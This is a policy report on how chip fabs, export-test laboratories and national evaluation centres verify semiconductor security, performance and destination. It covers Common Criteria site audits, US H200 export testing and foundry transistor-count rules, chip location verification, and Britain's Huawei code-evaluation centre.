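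The fab commissions the laboratory that audits it, and researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement in other industries. Preparing for the audit can cost far more than a visit. GlobalFoundries spent between €1 million and €10 million over two years on security and IT upgrades before its Dresden fab first obtained a certificate, according to Evertiq's *Globalfoundries Dresden certified to manufacture secure products*. NXP, a Dutch chip company and customer of the fab, was a key driver of the effort.

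The fab can use only an approved laboratory. In France and Germany, the state agency that issues the certificate also approves the laboratories. TrustCB, a certification body that runs its own scheme for sites, licenses its laboratories itself. French laboratories must also work to ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that passed a site that should have failed would risk its standing with the body that approved it.

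BSI's *Site certification* explains that the international agreements on recognising Common Criteria certificates do not automatically cover site certificates, and that the body certifying the product decides case by case whether to accept them. In practice, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities have accepted one another's site reports for more than a decade under an informal agreement, according to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*

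### The fabs that have let auditors in

These visits have become routine. Germany's BSI issued at least ten site certificates between late January and mid-April 2025. Two covered groups of TSMC fabs, one covered the headquarters and a fab of the Taiwanese foundry UMC, and another covered a Samsung production line at Hwaseong in South Korea. Others covered packaging and test companies, including Amkor's sites in Taiwan, so the audits of security chip production also extend beyond the fab.

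These are some of the certificates with public details:

| Site | Certification body | Laboratory | Issued | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries Fab 1, Dresden, Germany | BSI | Not named on the certificate | March 2024 | May 2026, then renewed to June 2028 |
| Samsung line P3, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | BSI | TÜV Informationstechnik | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| UMC headquarters and Fab 12A, Taiwan | BSI | TÜV Informationstechnik | March 2025 | May 2027 |
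| Giesecke+Devrient smart-card plant, Huangshi, China | ANSSI | SERMA Safety & Security | May 2025 | October 2027 |
| Hua Hong Fabs 7 and 9, Wuxi, China | ANSSI | SERMA Safety & Security | November 2025 | December 2027 |

The Samsung entry comes from BSI's *Samsung Electronics Pyeongtaek Factory building/line P3* (2024) and the UMC entry from BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025). In both cases, a German laboratory audited an Asian fab for a German agency.

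Companies accept these audits because their customers need them. TSMC calls Common Criteria certification a key factor in whether products such as chip passports and payment cards can go on sale. By June 2021 it had certificates for four of its large fabs and two packaging plants, which it describes as certified at EAL6. Assurance levels apply to products, so this means that the sites meet the manufacturing requirements for an EAL6 chip, but the chip must still pass its own evaluation.

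The audits cover only a small part of the industry. The Joint Interpretation Library wrote its requirements mainly for smart cards and similar devices. For larger equipment that relies on a protective casing, it does not require visits to every plant that makes the ordinary chips inside, because there may be a huge number of plants. An AI accelerator may come from a company whose fabs hold site certificates, but those certificates concern the handling of security chips.

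### A Chinese fab and a French laboratory

The Hua Hong audit is the most relevant to finding a verifier that rivals could both accept. ANSSI (2025) certified two fabs in Wuxi, near Shanghai, at Hua Hong Semiconductor's request. Both fabs make wafers, and Fab 7 also prepares customers' layout data. The laboratory, SERMA Safety & Security of Pessac in south-west France, reported a pass on every task. ANSSI found that the site met all the Minimum Site Security Requirements and was suitable for products up to EAL6. The audit remains valid until 11 December 2027. If ANSSI allowed the full two and a half years from the site visit, the visit took place around June 2025.

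ANSSI is part of the French government's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, so a Chinese chipmaker opened its production sites to a laboratory that reports to another country's security establishment, under a scheme in which China's government has no say. The same laboratory also assessed another site in China, the Huangshi plant of the German card maker Giesecke+Devrient, according to ANSSI's *Giesecke+Devrient (China) Technologies Co., Ltd. Huangshi Branch* (2025).

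Hua Hong's public documents do not explain why it agreed to the audit, but the terms suggest two reasons. The certificate has commercial value, because customers can have security chips made in Wuxi without arranging their own audit. The company also kept a lot of control over the process. It applied, chose the laboratory, and wrote the site security target, and it could have withdrawn or kept the certificate private.

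The audit also required little confidential information. The French rules limit evaluators to Common Criteria matters, and Fei notes that a site evaluation examines the procedures for handling products, with no actual product available. The evaluators could therefore work without a customer's chip design or the details of Hua Hong's manufacturing process.

Perhaps most important, nobody was accusing Hua Hong of anything. Fei's list of threats includes burglars, hired thieves, hackers, careless trainees and an employee who takes a bribe, all of whom would harm the fab as well as its customers. It leaves out the fab's management acting on its own account or on orders from the Chinese state.

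A verifier working for rival governments would lose most of these advantages. If it counted wafers to enforce a limit on computing power, the fab would gain little from a good result and could not suppress a bad one. If it looked for sabotage, the fab would be the suspect. The Wuxi audit is good evidence that foreign inspectors can gain access to a Chinese fab, but weak evidence that they could do so to investigate harder questions like these.

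### The European scheme and the Cyber Resilience Act

Since these audits began, the European Union has moved Common Criteria certification of products from national schemes to a shared one, EUCC. For example, Germany's BSI (2026) issued a product certificate that carries both an EUCC number and a German one.

TrustCB acknowledges that the regulation for the new EUCC scheme does not define a site certificate, which led some manufacturers to fear that the informal agreement between the national authorities would collapse. It reports that the authorities will continue to accept one another's reports. TrustCB sells site certification, so it has an interest in reassuring manufacturers, but the authorities have continued to do so. The 2026 certificate for GlobalFoundries Dresden cites both German and EUCC procedures.

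Chip factories now undergo audits under EU rules, but national agencies or bodies such as TrustCB still issue the site certificates. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) adapted the older rulebook for EUCC, and a second version has applied since December 2025, according to ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024). The EU adopted the method for writing reusable site reports that same month.

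The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, will probably increase demand for these audits. It classes smart cards and similar devices, including secure elements (protected chips that store keys), as "critical" products. Article 8 lets the European Commission make a certificate compulsory for a type of critical product. Where the Commission has not done so, the maker can instead use a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU member state. Either way, security chips will need an outside assessment once the Act's main obligations begin in December 2027. *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)*, a guide to the rules by the company Bauer Group, says that critical products must have an EUCC certificate, which is stricter than what the Act requires.

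However, an outside assessment of a chip need not include its fab. On the EUCC route, the Minimum Site Security Requirements apply when the evaluation covers the security of development and production. AI accelerators are not on the Act's list of critical products, so the Act gives their makers no comparable reason to invite auditors.

### What a site certificate leaves out

A site certificate covers only one of the four claims that buyers and governments want checked, site security, and even that with reservations. German certificates state that they are neither an endorsement nor a warranty of the site, and ANSSI states that its certification is not a recommendation. Both tie the result to the site security target, so a buyer who reads only the certificate does not know which threats the laboratory considered.

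The certificate does not include a chip count. Auditors check the numbers in the zero-balance records at a fab like Hua Hong's to see whether the tracking works, but they do not publish a total. The tracking covers sensitive products, which may be a small part of the fab's output. An inspector who wanted to count the accelerators a fab had produced would need the same kind of records for other production lines, and would have to check them against something the fab does not control, such as its purchases of blank wafers.

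The audit also cannot establish where the chips end up. The fab ships to the address its customer provides, using a freight company the customer chooses. An auditor can confirm that nobody in the warehouse could change the address unnoticed, but the audit does not cover whether the customer resells the chips.

The certificate also does not show that a given wafer is unaltered. Fab 7 in Wuxi receives customers' layout files and prepares them for the mask shop, one of the points where a single change would affect every chip. The audit covers the room where this is done, its locks and its user accounts, so it offers real protection against an intruder or a rogue engineer working alone, but very little against managers with the authority to change a file. The evaluators do not compare a finished chip with its layout. Fei's document also excludes the integrity of production machines from its list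 of assets, although the site has measures to protect them.

### Is auditing foreign production "largely illusory"?

The harshest criticism of factory audits comes from CEZAMAT, a research centre of the Warsaw University of Technology. Beck (2026), in *Limitations of auditability in production processes*, argues that no manufacturer would let outsiders onto the production line to see its trade secrets. Even if one did, the inspectors could not know whether the masks they were shown were the ones used in production, and a fab can add structures that appear on no mask. Checking finished chips is possible but slow and expensive, and a clean result applies only to the chip tested. Chips could also be altered during packaging. In his view, the only safe method is to design, make, package and test chips within one country, in institutions set up for the purpose. CEZAMAT concludes that auditability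 is "in practice, largely illusory" and cannot guarantee security by itself.

Beck also asserts that producers everywhere build backdoors into chips for their countries' security services. He gives no example, but the rest of his argument does not depend on this claim, since a buyer may reasonably want protection against backdoors even if none has come to light.

Beck is partly wrong about access. TSMC, UMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Hua Hong have all admitted outside evaluators, some repeatedly. But the evaluators checked security procedures and records, which is much less than Beck has in mind, so we can infer little from their visits about whether a fab would let someone watch the manufacturing steps.

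An auditor in the mask store cannot tell whether another set of masks exists. But nobody has to trust the masks, because the finished chip can be inspected instead. Puschner and colleagues found most of the hidden changes in their study without looking at a mask. Inspecting the chip can also reveal structures that were never on a mask, though changes in doping are expensive to find.

One clean chip is evidence about the others unless the fab treats some chips differently. Random sampling helps in that case, and a factory audit can provide evidence that a laboratory cannot. To alter only certain wafers, a fab would typically need at least one extra mask and a way to route those wafers separately. Hua Hong's site logs the arrival and destruction of masks and traces its sensitive products individually. Dishonest managers could falsify those records, but they would have to involve more people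 in the secret and keep the records consistent with those of the mask shop, the packaging company and the customer.

Few countries could adopt Beck's alternative of carrying out every step at home, and those that did would still be exposed to tampering in foreign design software and licensed circuit blocks. Employees at a domestic fab can also take bribes, a kind of threat that Common Criteria audits handle well.

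The remaining criticism is serious. If a government controls a fab and is willing to have its managers lie, a visit that the managers approved a month in advance will not expose them. Besides the audit, a buyer worried about this would need inspectors to choose chips at random from production and send them to a laboratory that has the layout, and a site certificate requires neither step.

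## Chip testing and attestation under United States export rules

A site certificate does not cover a chip's speed or destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, assigns part of this checking to private firms. A laboratory with no stake in the sale must test certain AI accelerators before an exporter ships them to China. Foundries that make advanced chips for outside designers can in some cases rely on a signed transistor count from the company that packages the chips.

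### Laboratory tests for H200 exports

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell advanced accelerators to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips on the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The change applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an H200 sold to a Chinese buyer under this policy has to pass through the United States, where it must also be tested.

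An application rests on several kinds of evidence, and the laboratory checks only the chip's technical specifications.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Laboratory checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance figures are as declared | Exporter | Yes |
| Sales to China delay no American orders and divert no foundry capacity from American customers | Exporter | No |
| China receives at most half as much computing power, in chips of that model, as American customers have | Exporter, from its sales figures | No |
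| No military, intelligence or weapons use | Exporter | No |
| Remote users in China, Russia and six other places are on a list | Buyer, through the exporter | No |
| The buyer screens its own customers | Buyer, through the exporter | No |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | Exporter, describing the buyer's site | No |

The Bureau undertakes to confirm relevant parts of this evidence routinely, by any method it considers appropriate.

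The exporter picks the laboratory and gives the Bureau its name and address. The laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the country and certifies that four figures are no higher than the exporter declared: the TPP, the total memory bandwidth, the interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips) and the capacity of the memory inside the package. The exporter must send the certificate to the Bureau before shipping. The Bureau explains in the rule's preamble that the laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. This stops the exporter from submitting only chips it knows will pass, but the rule sets no sample size and does not require anyone to seal the shipment after testing.

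### Who may run the laboratory

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States. No company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo may control it, directly or through a parent. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and it may not benefit from the export apart from its testing fee.

The rule does not specify who pays the laboratory, but presumably the exporter does, since it needs the certificate and chooses the laboratory. Common Criteria audits work the same way, except that an agency approves the laboratory beforehand. The American rule requires neither prior approval nor accreditation, so a laboratory could qualify without meeting ISO/IEC 17025. The Bureau's main control is its power to revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory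 then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells the Bureau that it has chosen another.

The ownership condition forbids the laboratory from owning part of the exporter, but does not forbid the exporter from owning part of the laboratory. In the preamble, the Bureau writes that testing laboratories must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, which would exclude such a laboratory. The legally binding text of the regulation omits this requirement. A lawyer could argue that a laboratory owned by the exporter benefits from the sale by more than its fee, and the Bureau could revoke its qualification without giving a reason. Even so, the rules for a Type A inspection body are stricter, since they also cover shared owners.

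The Bureau does not name any laboratories in the rule, and exporters have to disclose their choice of laboratory only to the Bureau. Chinese buyers therefore have no public register showing who tested their chips.

The American government's position is also awkward. According to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, President Trump agreed to the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the government. The rule forbids the laboratory to profit from the export, but the government can dismiss the laboratory and earns money on every chip sold. The arrangement gives American officials a check that is independent of Nvidia, but for a Chinese ministry, the laboratory is an American company working under American law at the discretion of an American agency.

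### Performance, but not security

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the policy, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as a way to verify a product's "performance and security". The rule is narrower. It requires the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities and functions, and all four figures it lists describe speed or memory. It mentions security only as a duty of the buyer, who must protect the chips and screen the people who use them.

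The rule does not require anyone to search the chips for hidden changes, though a reader of the press release might think someone had done so. The laboratory does not need a layout from Nvidia and does not take chips apart, so its certificate does not show whether they contain hardware Trojans. The rule also gives Chinese buyers who fear American tampering a new reason to worry, because every chip must go through a laboratory in the United States before delivery.

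### Measuring an H200 against the limit

TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) that a chip can perform per second at its peak, counted in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

which matches the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm commentary. That is 75 percent of the limit of 21,000. The same commentary gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,919, only 0.4 percent under the limit.

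A chip's peak speed rises in proportion to its clock frequency. An H200 would need a clock 33 percent faster to reach the limit, while an MI325X would need one 0.4 percent faster. A slight firmware change to the MI325X's top clock speed could be enough, and a laboratory speed test cannot rule that out.

TPP is a theoretical peak, and real programs run somewhat below it, so a measured speed under the limit does not prove that a chip's TPP is under the limit. The rule prescribes no method, but a careful laboratory would calculate the peak from the number of active computing units and the maximum clock speed, then use a timed run to check that the declared numbers are plausible.

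The test works well against crude substitution. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a B200 shipped as an H200 would run roughly twice as fast as declared. But an exporter has little reason to try this, and the performance claim the laboratory checks was the one least in doubt, because the H200 is a mass-market product with published specifications. The rule requires that the chip already be on sale in the United States, so the laboratory can buy one and compare. The applicant must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch, which makes it harder to substitute a special version.

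### What happened in 2026

By the time the rule came out, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to Reuters, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Saif Khan, a former technology official at the White House National Security Council, estimated that the rule would allow about two million such chips into China and warned that the checks on Chinese cloud companies' customers would be hard to enforce.

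The first deliveries took months. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports that China had agreed to let the chips in and that Washington might limit each customer to 75,000. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee on 14 July that the quantity of H200s shipped was "trivial". By then the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. Limited numbers reached those two companies in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States allowed each of them up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

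American testing was only one of the barriers, since the Chinese government was also deciding case by case what to let in. There have been too few shipments to tell whether the laboratories did their work well.

In November, problems emerged with the buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises an investigation by *The New York Times* into New Matrix, a company that had passed the Commerce Department's review. Its listed address was an empty building in an industrial park northwest of Beijing, and staff at the property management office had no record of the company. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front.

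Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes at least one other case, in which the newspaper found empty offices at the addresses of two approved companies. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks. The reports do not establish that either company received chips or passed any on.

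A chip test could not have caught this. The laboratory examines the goods before they leave the United States, and an H200 with accurate specifications can still go to a company that is not at its stated address. The rule requires an outside laboratory to check the performance claim, but leaves the exporter, the buyer and the Bureau to establish who the buyer is.

### Counting transistors at the foundry

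The laboratory test applies to finished chips that an American company wants to sell. Chips that a foreign foundry makes for an outside designer pose a different problem for the Bureau, because the designer may lie about what the chip is for. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* described the case that led to a rule on this. TSMC had made chips for the Chinese company Sophgo, and these turned out to be the computing dies of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Sophgo a front company and said Huawei obtained millions of the dies.

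Earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons why that guidance was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even from that file.

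The US export rule that took effect in January 2025 reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted data centre accelerator. Unless it can overcome that presumption, it must get a licence where the rules require one.

It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on the Bureau's list of approved designers, or counts as an "authorized" designer. The original list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm.
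- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a separate approved list does the packaging and attests the same. That list had 24 companies.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates the transistor count without access to the design, by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and falls under the limit, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and exceed it. A foundry that sells bare dies cannot know how many the customer intends to put in each package. The rule therefore requires a signature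 from the company that assembles the package, which can know the number.

Transistor count is a good choice of measurement because a packager can estimate it knowing only the manufacturing process and the size and number of the dies. Checking performance or integrity would require handling working chips or secret layouts. An outsider could also repeat the count later, since a coarse X-ray of the finished package, which commercial laboratories already offer, would show how many dies it contains.

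The rule does not require such a repeat. The packager works in the same production chain as the foundry, usually for the same customer, so its attestation comes from a party to the business, not a third party. Several companies on the packagers' list, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, also run fabs. The rule does not require anyone to open a package to check the figure.

The Bureau relies on vetting the companies. To compile the original list of packagers, it identified firms already working on such chips outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and American export control agencies then reviewed each one using public and government information. Later applicants must describe their ownership and record-keeping, and the reviewing committee considers whether it needs to visit the site. A listed company has something to lose because the Bureau can remove it from the list.

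"Authorized" designers face a lighter version of these requirements. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of countries that mostly belong to multilateral export control arrangements, with no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reports its sales to them every quarter. A vetting form includes questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether anyone appears to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes" answer, it must investigate further before going ahead.

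### Was the foundry rule in force?

For much of 2025 and 2026, companies disagreed about whether they had to follow these provisions. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in the same week as the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware reports that the announcement covered the foundry rule too, but Moolenaar writes in his letter that it left unclear whether a foundry like TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

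The Bureau of Industry and Security acted as though the rule still applied. Authorized designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. Days before that date, the Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and the Bureau more time to process applications. A designer that applies after 31 December counts as authorized for only 180 days while it waits. The Bureau expected the extension to bring 75 more applications and 20 more approved designers.

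### The November 2026 changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrowed the use of transistor counts. It uses "super intelligence" throughout in place of the earlier rules' "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires the new term. Unusually, other parts of the government wrote the rule, which the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

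Foundries and packagers can no longer use their own transistor counts to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a listed country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the listed countries include China and the other arms-embargoed states, two further groups of restricted countries, and Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers from these places generally have to be approved or authorized. Foundries therefore have to check the location of both the customer and its ultimate parent.

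The change is meant to stop the use of front companies. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) describes a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts that each stay under the transistor limit, and order the parts from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The Bureau itself says the change gives it oversight of companies from certain countries that seek advanced production elsewhere.

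If a customer orders chips with 25 billion transistors each, the packager can truthfully attest to that number, and the customer can later connect many of the chips on a circuit board or through a network. The transistor count does not show who will use the chips or how many will work together. A neutral laboratory's count would have the same limit.

The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager transfers a restricted accelerator for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorized because Israel is outside the qualifying groups of countries, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

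Foundries and their smaller customers bear much of the burden. According to 이, the designers that had used the transistor counts were mainly small and medium-sized firms without approved status, and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments on hold while it reviewed its Chinese and non-Chinese customers. TSMC has not confirmed this. Nikkei's source complained that the rule extends far beyond data centre chips, to smartphone processors and chips for autonomous driving, because the 16/14-nanometre process is about ten years old and widely used. The objection has some merit, though the rule does not affect phone chips from approved designers such as Apple or Qualcomm. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027.

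The November rule thus puts less weight on what a chip contains and more on who designed it. Government committees vet the designers, using ownership records and other information that outsiders cannot see. An official's judgement that a company is not a front is much harder to check than a foundry's measurement of a die, which is easy to repeat. The reports about New Matrix concern that kind of judgement, made in a different licensing process.

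### Customers of the customer

The rule also covers chips in data centres outside China that do computing for Chinese companies. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H200s, or fewer than 100 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that share computing work count together towards this limit.

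To show that it did not know, the seller has to obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the seller must presume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt. This design is useful for a verifier with no right of entry because it gives the data centre a reason to open its records. But the data centre still compiles the evidence, and the seller reads it. The rule requires no independent auditor at this step, although the January rule requires one for an H200's speed, which is easy to check.

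Companies with American headquarters can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if the seller files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these must include the product, the quantity, the final destination and the parent companies of everyone involved. Over time, the reports could give the Bureau a record of where large numbers of accelerators were supposed to go, though someone would still have to check that record against the chips themselves.

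### Visiting the buyer

American officials make that comparison by visiting the buyer, either before the Bureau grants a licence or after the chips arrive. In an end-use check, an official goes to the address, asks what the company does, and looks for the goods. At New Matrix's address, an official would presumably have seen what the newspaper's reporters saw. A visit after delivery can confirm that chips with the right serial numbers are in the racks that day.

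Neither such an official nor the host government is a neutral third party. Checks in China require the consent of the Chinese commerce ministry, which can delay them. In October 2022, the Bureau responded by setting deadlines. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the Bureau puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, the Bureau can move the company to the Entity List, where any controlled sale to it generally requires a licence.

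The penalty falls on the company, which then has a reason to press its own government for permission. A body trusted by both sides would not need this threat, but a neutral inspector that could not withhold licences would have no comparable way to press a buyer who refused entry.

### Asking the chip where it is

Physical visits are slow, and a buyer can move chips the day after one. Location verification can check chips continuously and remotely. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

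If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

d ≤ c × t / 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within about 1,000 kilometres. Singapore and Hong Kong are roughly 2,600 kilometres apart, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, even at the speed of light. That delay would distinguish it from a chip in a Malaysian data centre that normally answers in two or three milliseconds.

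A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can make it seem closer only if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine. A missing or late answer is ambiguous, because the chip may be switched off or on a slow network. Timing can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not New Matrix's building from another company's data centre elsewhere in Beijing. It also does not show who is using the chip.

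Members of Congress have tried to make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using methods that were already feasible. Licensed exporters would have to promptly report to the Bureau any credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill also let the Bureau itself check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of them.

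This closes part of the gap that laboratory testing leaves for American officials after the chips depart, but it also means that a foreign buyer's chips send information about their owner to an American company or agency. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Beijing would view the mechanism differently if a body that both governments trusted ran the servers and could show that the chip's response contained only the signed number. Neither the bill as introduced nor the November rule provides for such a body.

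## National evaluation centres and disputes over their neutrality

Washington and Beijing have no evaluator that both trust, so governments have set up their own or told buyers whose evaluators to avoid. Britain tried an unusual arrangement from 2010, in which engineers with British security clearance examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in a centre that Huawei owned. This is a single case, limited to network equipment and its software, but it left a detailed public record of what a state can learn when a supplier it distrusts opens its code.

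### Huawei's own evaluators

BT, a British telecoms operator, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply its new network, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. Ministers heard about it only in 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. By then the government could do little except manage the risk. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government.

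Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reports that the committee objected to this "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff instead.

Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, rejected that advice in the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but thought it the best way to keep full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of outside suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone not employed by Huawei. A chip verifier would face the same problem with the foundry's standard cells and the circuit blocks that designers license from other firms.

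Darroch's remedy was to leave the staff on Huawei's payroll and give the state more control over them. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) sets out the resulting division of powers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the table is the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber security.

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Huawei, from November 2020 through a separate company |
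| Annual budget | Huawei and the centre, by agreement |
| Staff clearance | NCSC sponsored it, at the level required of intelligence officers |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ, in consultation with Huawei |
| Choice of products to examine | NCSC |
| Oversight Board | NCSC's chief executive as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy chair |
| Audit of independence | Ernst & Young, paid by the British government |

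This was not a third-party check under the ISO definitions, because the maker owned the evaluator and a government with an interest in the outcome directed it. However, each side's control offset the other's. Huawei could not choose which products the staff examined, and the government could not publish findings before Huawei's executives had commented on them as Board members. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed. In practice all the members, including Huawei's, approved the 2019 and 2021 reports, which makes the harsh findings in them more credible.

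### What the auditors checked

The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, commissioned a yearly audit of whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Ernst & Young's auditors held the same high security clearance as the centre's staff. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of work, the help Huawei gave and the reporting of results. The chair and the deputy chair both had to approve the auditor, so Huawei had a say in who audited its influence.

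The Board limited Ernst & Young's audit, which did not assess the staff's technical ability, the security of the building and its computers, or whether this way of overseeing Huawei made sense. The NCSC reviewed technical competence separately, although it also directed the centre's work.

The audit for 2020 found two problems that a future verifier should expect. The centre's managing director ran its finances and staff under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter lapsed on 20 December, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. Huawei also missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, and auditors had found late deliveries in earlier years too. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that neither problem had affected the work. But a verifier that depends on the company it evaluates for annual authorisation and for every sample can lose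 its independence without open interference.

The Board complained in 2021 that a contractual matter, which it did not describe, had in practice limited NCSC's freedom to choose products.

### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre had about 40 employees. New recruits worked under escort, typically for six months, until their clearance came through. In 2018 one recruit failed vetting and had to leave. British security teams judged the building secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

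Programmers write source code, which a build process turns into the binary code that runs on the equipment. A reviewer can learn about the equipment from source code only if the binary was built from it. The centre therefore tried to build Huawei's products itself and compare the results with the versions that Huawei's engineers in China had released. The two could differ, but the centre had to be able to explain every difference.

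The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) states that the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one of the four trial products Huawei supplied, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The machines on which Huawei built its software still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same input. After eight years of access, the Board could not be confident that the code reviewers had read was the code running in British networks.

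The situation improved in 2020, when Huawei provided eight builds that met NCSC's requirement. It promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

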